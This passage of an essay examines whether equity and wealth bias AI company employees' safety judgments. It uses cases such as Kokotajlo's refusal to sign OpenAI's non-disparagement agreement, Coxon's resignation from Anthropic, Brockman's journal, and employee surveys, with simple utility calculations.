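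Pledges can also extend the conflict of interest to people outside the company. A reviewer whose salary depends on gifts of Anthropic shares would have a reason to want a high share price, even without owning any shares. Anthropic's safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's 2026 revision and is married to Daniela Amodei, has noted that employees could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to do such reviews. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies, their executives and the people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Several other safety organizations have no published policy on donations from AI companies' employees.

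### Karnofsky's reasons for not divesting

Karnofsky's household has made a large pledge but can still keep a large stake. He disclosed that his wife had pledged 80% of her Anthropic equity, that the pledge was not legally binding, and that it did not cover her shares in OpenAI, where she used to work. A 20% fall in Anthropic's shares from the offer price would have cost the charities about $3.2 billion and the couple about $800 million.

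Karnofsky had another reason, besides the shares' voting rights, for keeping some of them. He argued in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that selling or donating them all would change little because, as the husband of an AI company's president, he could not claim to be impartial whether or not she owned equity. He said that his conflict of interest was significant and was not going away, and that readers would have to decide how much weight to give it.

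He is right that divesting would not make him impartial. His wife's career and reputation would still depend on the company, and he would still hear her view of it at home. But this doesn't show that the financial part of the conflict is small, because someone with two reasons to favor a company may become less biased by losing one. Divesting would change little only if the marriage alone biased him about as much as the marriage and the shares together, which is possible but hard to know.

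The argument about votes has weakened since he made it. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, the founders now jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, regardless of how much of the company they own. Daniela Amodei could therefore sell or donate many shares without giving up her part in that control. Protos listed her, her brother Dario and Karnofsky among those who sold shares in April 2026.

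Karnofsky's position has changed too. He had said that at Carnegie, a think tank, he would have no authority over grants or other significant resources beyond his time and his arguments. Outsiders could check those arguments on their merits. He now works at Anthropic, where he has helped write the rules for managing its risks. Outsiders can't check his judgment as easily when it depends on information inside the company.

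In his defense, he said that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him. He also believed that nearly everything he advocated would lower the value of his wife's equity, if it had any effect. These positions are better evidence than a claim of pure motives, because outsiders can examine them and estimate their cost to the company. But they don't rule out bias, because someone can sincerely support a rule that costs the company a little and still find reasons to reject one that would cost it far more.

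### What Bankman-Fried's fraud can show

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was the best-known champion of effective altruism and its idea of "earning to give". The Next Web's *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* describes this as trying to get as rich as possible in order to donate the money. Bankman-Fried said that extra money stayed almost as valuable to him even as he grew very rich, because he planned to give it away. FTX collapsed in 2022, and he later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

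When each extra dollar is worth almost as much as the last, enormous risks can look attractive. Suppose a donor is offered a bet with a 51% chance of doubling her fortune and a 49% chance of wiping it out. She gains 2% on average, so she should accept if every dollar is worth the same to her. If she bets everything ten times in a row, her average gain is 22%, but she has about a 99.9% chance of ending up with nothing. Someone who wanted the money for herself would normally refuse the first bet, because losing everything would hurt her much more than doubling her fortune would help.

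This reasoning removes one ordinary reason for a rich person to become cautious, which is that she already has enough money. It doesn't justify fraud, but a donor who thinks each further billion will save many lives may also find it easier to excuse how she gets it, as in moral licensing.

His case shows that great wealth and a public commitment to give it away are not enough to keep someone honest. It doesn't show that his views about charity caused the fraud. According to Transformer, he also spent money on private jets and a luxury penthouse in the Bahamas, so he may have wanted wealth and status for himself all along. Either his charitable aims were sincere and did not restrain him, or they were insincere and many intelligent people failed to notice, which is a reason not to rely on what rich donors say about their motives.

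We also can't infer from one fraud how often wealthy donors behave badly. People remember Bankman-Fried because his crime was spectacular, and nobody has counted the donors with similar views who ran honest businesses. To learn whether valuing each extra dollar almost as much as the last makes misconduct more likely, we would need to compare such donors with equally rich people who had similar opportunities but no plan to give their money away.

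Unlike most AI staff, he also ran his own company. A typical Anthropic employee can't move the company's money or release a model alone. His fraud was deliberate, whereas a safety evaluator can reach a biased conclusion without lying to anyone. For example, she might decide that an alarming test was faulty when a rising share price would let her pay for many more malaria nets.

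## What have AI staff done when money and judgment pulled apart?

Some AI employees have had to choose between money and their own judgment, publicly enough for outsiders to estimate how much money was at stake. If being rich frees people from the pull of money, the richest staff should find it easiest to give money up, but if commitment to the mission frees them, committed staff should give it up even when they aren't rich.

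### Daniel Kokotajlo's OpenAI shares

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and safety at OpenAI for two years. He resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticize the company. Kokotajlo refused, even though staff who didn't sign risked losing shares that had already vested.

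News outlets estimated Daniel Kokotajlo's equity at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, which supports whistleblowers at AI companies. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong started by the user simeon_c, Kokotajlo wrote that the equity was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. If the shares were worth $1.7 million and made up 85% of the family's net worth, losing them would have reduced it from about $2 million to about $300,000. At γ = 1, that loss would matter about 190 times as much as the $20,000 payment matters to the physician in the earlier example.

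Wealth saturation can't explain this choice, since he told people that his family was doing fine but wasn't rich by the industry's standards. A higher γ also makes his sacrifice look larger, because each of the last few hundred thousand dollars is then worth much more than each dollar he was risking. His refusal is better evidence for the mission argument.

Kokotajlo kept his equity in the end. Vox published an investigation of the exit agreements on May 17, and OpenAI contacted him within three hours, according to AIWI. The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the company would not cancel any former employee's vested equity. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that OpenAI had never done so and never would. Kokotajlo couldn't have known this when he refused, though he may have hoped for it. Even if he saw only a 50% chance of losing the shares, his expected loss would have been about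 95 times the physician's stake at γ = 1.

Kokotajlo had other reasons to refuse. He wanted to remain free to criticize OpenAI, although he didn't yet know what he would say and was a bit scared of media attention. Refusing may also have helped his career. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion argued that signing such an agreement should probably disqualify a person from leading roles in AI safety, and Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project. But a possible career benefit is a small and uncertain reward for risking most of his family's savings.

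He formed his low opinion of OpenAI while most of his wealth was in its shares, so owning them did not keep him from an unwelcome conclusion. But it made stating that conclusion financially risky. Equity can therefore do harm without changing a person's beliefs, because sharing an accurate judgment can cost them money.

Most of the people who faced the same choice seem to have signed. Scholl, who questioned Karnofsky about his wife's shares, co-wrote a post estimating that more than 500 people may have done so. The agreements also prohibited staff from acknowledging the agreements' existence, so the public heard about one person who refused and no one who signed. Many signers probably had no criticism to make and gave up little by signing, but others may have had a lot to say.

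In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Five of the 13 still worked at the companies they were warning about. Of those five, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name and the four at OpenAI signed anonymously. Fear for their shares could explain the anonymity, but so could fear of losing their jobs or their colleagues' trust.

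OpenAI's control over share sales gave staff another reason to keep quiet. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that employees of a private company often can't sell their shares until the company arranges a sale, so the company can threaten their savings without firing anyone. This power should weaken once the shares trade on a stock exchange and the restrictions on sales expire.

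### Jacob Coxon's four months at Anthropic

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the company and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". He had worked at Anthropic for four months. He told Mills that its staff must stay for six months before any equity vests, so he left with none.

The size of Coxon's grant isn't public. If it matched Benson's estimate for 2026 hires ($10 million to $20 million at a $2 trillion valuation) and vested evenly over four years, the first six months' portion would be worth $1.25 million to $2.5 million. Coxon could have had that portion by staying two more months. The rest would have taken years to earn, and many people leave jobs before four years are over, so it is less clear that he gave it up for his principles.

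He was probably not poor, because he still held OpenAI equity after more than two years there. OpenAI's stock-based pay in 2025 averaged about $1.5 million per employee, according to the Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History*. If he had $4 million, passing up another $1.25 million would matter about 27 times as much to him as the payment does to the physician at γ = 1, and about 12 times as much at γ = 2.

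Coxon said the financial cost barely figured in his decision to leave, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026). Either the mission argument or the wealth argument could explain that. He may have cared far more about the danger than about the money, or his OpenAI shares may have made him feel secure enough to leave. But the wealth argument requires that savings make a person more likely to become worried, and they only make it easier to act on a worry.

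He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That was true, but as an OpenAI shareholder he could still gain from a rival's bad publicity. This motive is unlikely, because he also criticized OpenAI, writing that many people there had not taken in what was at stake for civilization.

His beliefs about the future may also have made the shares less valuable to him. If someone thinks everyone will die with probability q before she can spend her money, its expected value to her is about 1 − q times what it would otherwise be. A 10% risk hardly changes the decision. Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, and at that level she loses only about 30% as much by leaving. The most alarmed people may therefore give up less than the dollar amounts suggest.

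Coxon may have left partly for relief. A week before resigning, he had moved from training models to research on making them safer, but a "feeling of impending doom" remained. After only four months, he had also had less time than a long-serving employee to become loyal to his colleagues. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He objected to the race and to the safety compromises that companies might make later under pressure. His resignation therefore doesn't show that money had already distorted a particular safety decision.

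### Agreeing with the warning and staying

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, known as alignment science. He replied to Coxon's post that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) also quoted Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic. Speaking for himself, Marks said that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction.

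While Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, two of its team leaders told prospective investors that the company's work could end in extinction. This suggests that owning shares doesn't make staff deny danger altogether.

However, their posts may have put little money at risk. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views, and ten weeks later Anthropic still sold shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. If an employee's post lowered the company's value by 0.1%, the employee with $45 million in shares would lose $45,000. At γ = 1, that loss would matter to him about a tenth as much as the physician's stake matters to her. Hubinger's holdings aren't public, so we can't do the calculation for him.

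In another post, quoted by Financial Express (2026), he said that the risk from present models was low, as Anthropic had said in its latest Risk Report, and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves. Bias from owning shares could lead him to worry about systems nobody sells yet while judging products already on sale to be low-risk, since a finding of danger in current models would hurt sales much sooner. An unbiased reading of the evidence could lead him to the same view, since current models can do less than the systems he fears.

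People may stay at an AI company for reasons other than money. Someone who thinks nobody knows how to align superintelligence, and who is good at alignment research, has an excellent reason to continue it. Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and Coxon gave a similar account of why Anthropic's staff carry on. As in the earlier model of a committed employee, a greater danger can make the same work seem more necessary. So we can't tell from someone's public alarm whether she would stop if the evidence called for it.

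Marks also said that more senior employees are more concerned. If he is right, and if senior employees own more shares, the people with the most equity are the most concerned. That would be evidence against the simple theory that owning more shares leads to more reassuring beliefs. But this is one person's impression, and Anthropic's early recruits came largely from the AI safety community, so senior staff may have been more worried to begin with. They could still be less worried than they would have been without shares.

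### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026 staff at leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks, and urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Financial Express counted 1,386 signatures. The signatories included five Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg.

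People with enormous fortunes in AI signed a statement that could slow the growth of those fortunes if governments acted on it. This suggests that at least some shareholders can admit the technology may need limits.

But a slowdown that applies to every company costs a shareholder much less than one that applies only to hers. Suppose the AI industry is worth $3 trillion and her company accounts for a third of that. If the company slows down alone and falls to a quarter of the industry's value, it loses $250 billion. If all companies slow down and the industry loses 5% of its value, her company loses $50 billion. With $45 million in its shares, she would lose about $11 million in the first case and about $2 million in the second. She might even gain if the slowdown kept new competitors from catching up.

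The signers also asked for the means to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. One more name on a long list hardly changes what a government does. Junior employees who signed were agreeing in public with some of the most senior people in their field, and most of them probably gave up nothing by signing.

We also can't learn much from the people who didn't sign. Even if every signer had come from Anthropic or OpenAI, which had roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, they would have made up only about 15% of the two companies' staff. The others may have disagreed, disliked public statements, never seen the letter, or worried about its effect on their shares.

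The statement is good evidence that many people can own AI shares and still believe development may need to slow down, but it is much weaker evidence of what they would recommend if only their own company had to stop.

### When nearly everyone at OpenAI threatened to leave

OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023. Nearly all of the company's employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. A sale of employee shares was pending, so staff who hoped to sell had good reason to fear the company's collapse.

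Employees clearly had a financial reason to sign the letter, but they may also have trusted Altman, thought the board had acted badly, wanted to keep their teams together, or felt pressure as their colleagues' names appeared. Even someone who cared only about safety could have signed because they believed a collapse would scatter the safety researchers. Since all these motives led to the same action, the letter can't show which of them mattered.

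The near-unanimity limits how much equity could explain. If 95% of staff signed and everyone who didn't was in the quarter with the least equity, 80% of that quarter would still have signed. People evidently didn't need an unusually large stake to join in, although newcomers also had future grants to protect.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, was one of the few who refused to sign the letter. He says he later wrote a memo criticizing the company's security and shared it with the board after a serious incident, and that OpenAI then looked for a reason to fire him and accused him of leaking information. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi warned that this was only Aschenbrenner's side of the story, though OpenAI had not responded to it after more than a week. If his account is accurate, independent judgment was risky at OpenAI, but the memo may have hurt him more than his refusal to sign.

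Altman soon returned, so the signers never had to carry out their threat. Kokotajlo and Coxon did leave their jobs, which is stronger evidence of what they were prepared to lose.

### Greg Brockman's journal

The journal of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is a rare example of what someone wrote privately about money before becoming rich. Elon Musk, who had helped fund OpenAI as a nonprofit, sued Brockman and Altman for turning it into a business, and Musk's lawyers presented the journal as evidence.

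In September 2017, during a struggle with Musk over control of OpenAI, Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" *‘He wanted to be CEO’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the line from the judge's order sending the case to trial. In November 2017, Brockman and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. Brockman then acknowledged in writing that Musk could correctly say they had not been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit company.

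At the trial in May 2026, Greg Brockman testified that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyer asked why he had not given most of it to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Brockman answered that he and others had put "blood, sweat, and tears" into the company after Musk left. *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake* adds that he valued the foundation's stake at more than $150 billion, about five times his own.

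The journal shows that a founder of an organization with a charitable mission was thinking about a personal fortune while the organization's future structure was in dispute. Even if the Anthropic employee who replied under Carlsmith's post never thought about equity, we can't assume the same of founders.

But Brockman could ask how to become a billionaire without letting the answer decide what he did. OpenAI also needed far more money than its donors were providing. Vinod Khosla, who invested $50 million, told Fortune that there was no other source. A for-profit company could both serve the mission by attracting investors and make Brockman rich, so we can't tell from the journal which reason he would have followed if they had conflicted. Musk's lawyers also had a strong reason to pick the most damaging lines.

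In court, Brockman talked about what he and his colleagues had earned rather than what he needed. Like the doctors in training who had been reminded of their sacrifices, a founder who sees his shares as fair payment for years of hard work may stop seeing them as a conflict of interest, even if he wants to spend very little.

The trial did not settle whether he had put money before the mission. The advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the case, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The jurors never decided whether Altman and Brockman had breached a duty to the original mission, as Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* noted. Musk said he would appeal.

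### Accepting and refusing Meta's offers

In 2025 Meta offered leading researchers and executives at rival companies pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and in rare cases $1 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported that more than 20 people from OpenAI accepted jobs there. Amodei said that several Anthropic employees turned Meta down.

The table compares a hypothetical offer of this kind with the sums that Kokotajlo risked and Brockman kept. Each figure is a multiple of what the $20,000 payment is worth to the physician, calculated with the same utility formula as before. The figures ignore future earnings; including them would make Kokotajlo's loss look smaller.

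| Choice | γ = 1 | γ = 1.26 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo risks $1.7 million out of $2 million | 190 | 250 | 570 |
| A researcher with $50 million refuses another $200 million | 160 | 57 | 3 |
| Brockman keeps $29 billion beyond his first $1 billion | 340 | 45 | 0.2 |

At γ = 2, the $29 billion would be worth less to Brockman than $20,000 is to the physician. If γ is that high, he must have kept the shares for something other than what they could buy, such as control, pride or a feeling that he had earned them. At γ = 1, the extra billions would still be very tempting. Each case is a problem for the wealth argument, which holds only if the money has stopped mattering to him and nothing else about the shares matters either.

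The table also shows why defenders can't fully use the same refusal to argue both that AI staff are too rich to be tempted and that they are committed to their mission. If γ is high, a researcher with $50 million gives up little by refusing Meta's $200 million, so her refusal is weak evidence of her commitment. If γ is low, her refusal is stronger evidence of commitment, but she isn't too rich to be tempted.

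Refusing to move to Meta may not have been a financial sacrifice. A $50 million stake in Anthropic at the time of its February 2026 staff sale would have grown to about $214 million by the listing in November, ignoring dilution from any new shares. A researcher who had moved to Meta in 2025 would also have forfeited any unvested shares. Anyone who foresaw some of that growth had a selfish reason to stay as well as a principled one.

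Those who accepted may also have wanted more than money. Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT, left OpenAI for Meta and became its chief AI scientist. Meta could have attracted him with the position or with computing power. In July 2026 he signed "Pacing the Frontier", so moving to a company that was making enormous offers did not stop him from publicly supporting tools for slowing AI down.

We don't know how many people Meta approached, so we can't calculate an acceptance rate from the 20 or more who accepted. Their employer's response is more informative. In August 2025, OpenAI gave some researchers and engineers one-time bonuses, some worth millions of dollars. It later told staff that it would stop making them wait six months for their first equity to vest, the kind of rule that left Coxon with no Anthropic shares.

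OpenAI knows its staff much better than outsiders do, and it would have had little reason to spend so much on keeping them if it thought they were all too rich or too devoted to care about pay. This is good evidence that money still affects where AI staff choose to work, but it doesn't show that money affects what they believe about risk.

### Surveys of company and university researchers

Surveys can reach people who never resign or sign anything. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers to take a survey in summer 2024, and analyzed 4,260 responses. About 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organizations, and the other 23%, or roughly 980 people, worked in industry or government.

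Researchers at companies were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI, as we would expect if working for a company makes danger easier to dismiss. They were also less likely to name environmental damage as their biggest worry (0%, compared with 2% at universities and research organizations).

Other answers fit that explanation less well. Among industry researchers, 43% said companies should train AI models on people's text and images only with explicit permission, compared with 47% of academic researchers. The difference was not statistically significant, even though such a rule would cost AI companies a great deal. Industry researchers were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% compared with 4%), although hype can raise a company's value.

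We can learn little about equity itself from these results, because an industry researcher could work for a bank, a carmaker or a small start-up and own few or no AI shares. The response rate was only 7.6%, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. O'Donovan and colleagues chose not to ask for probabilities of catastrophe, because they think such questions hide how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. We therefore can't use their survey to check whether company staff give lower estimates of extreme risk than academics do.

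An earlier survey, run in 2022 by the research group AI Impacts, did ask machine learning researchers for probabilities. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked about people losing control of advanced AI, Nolan reported. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is at least as high. His job and any shares he holds have evidently not made him less worried than a typical researcher. But safety researchers usually start out more worried than others, so any shares could still have affected his estimate.

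In *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*, Gantt mentions an anonymous 2024 survey in which many employees of Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic said they were worried about their employers' approach to AI. Anonymity should have made it easier to answer honestly. However, without a matching group of university researchers, we can't say whether the employees were more or less worried than people without their financial interests.

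Even a large difference between the two groups would not show that shares caused it. People who think AI is fairly safe are probably more willing to join a company that builds it. Company researchers may also know more about unreleased models, which could make them more or less worried.

### Three companies with the same five resignations

We can't simply count resignations, though they seem like natural evidence because they are dramatic and costly. For example, suppose three companies each have 5,000 employees, and five people at each publicly resign because they think the work is too dangerous.

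| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who would think the work too dangerous if they owned no shares | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| Staff whose shares lead them to a more reassuring view | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Staff who think the work too dangerous but keep quiet to protect their shares | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Staff who resign publicly | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Equity has no effect at Company A. At Company B it keeps 45 people quiet, and at Company C it changes what 45 people believe. An outsider sees the same five resignations at all three. An anonymous survey could reveal the 45 people at Company B, but not those at Company C, who would sincerely say they see no reason to leave.

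A worried employee may also stay to make the work safer, as Hubinger may have done, so we could not work out whom money had influenced even from a complete list of people who stayed. A list of people who left would not be enough either, because they may have had other offers, been exhausted or already sold enough shares to retire.

Companies can make the public record even less complete. According to a US government report cited by Sayidali and colleagues, even unenforceable confidentiality agreements discourage employees from reporting problems, because employees don't know the agreements are unenforceable. Sayidali and colleagues also describe how OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her objections. Whatever the reason, colleagues who heard about it may have become less willing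 to object.

Individual cases can still disprove sweeping claims. Kokotajlo's refusal shows that equity doesn't silence everyone, and Brockman's journal shows that mission-driven leaders sometimes think about getting rich. But supporters and critics of AI companies can each find a memorable example, and we can't infer from either one how common such behavior is.

The choices in these cases were also unlike most choices in safety work. Kokotajlo knew roughly how much money he might lose by refusing to sign an agreement. An evaluator deciding whether to repeat an alarming test has no such warning that her shares are involved. She might give up a fortune when the choice is that clear and still be biased about the test.
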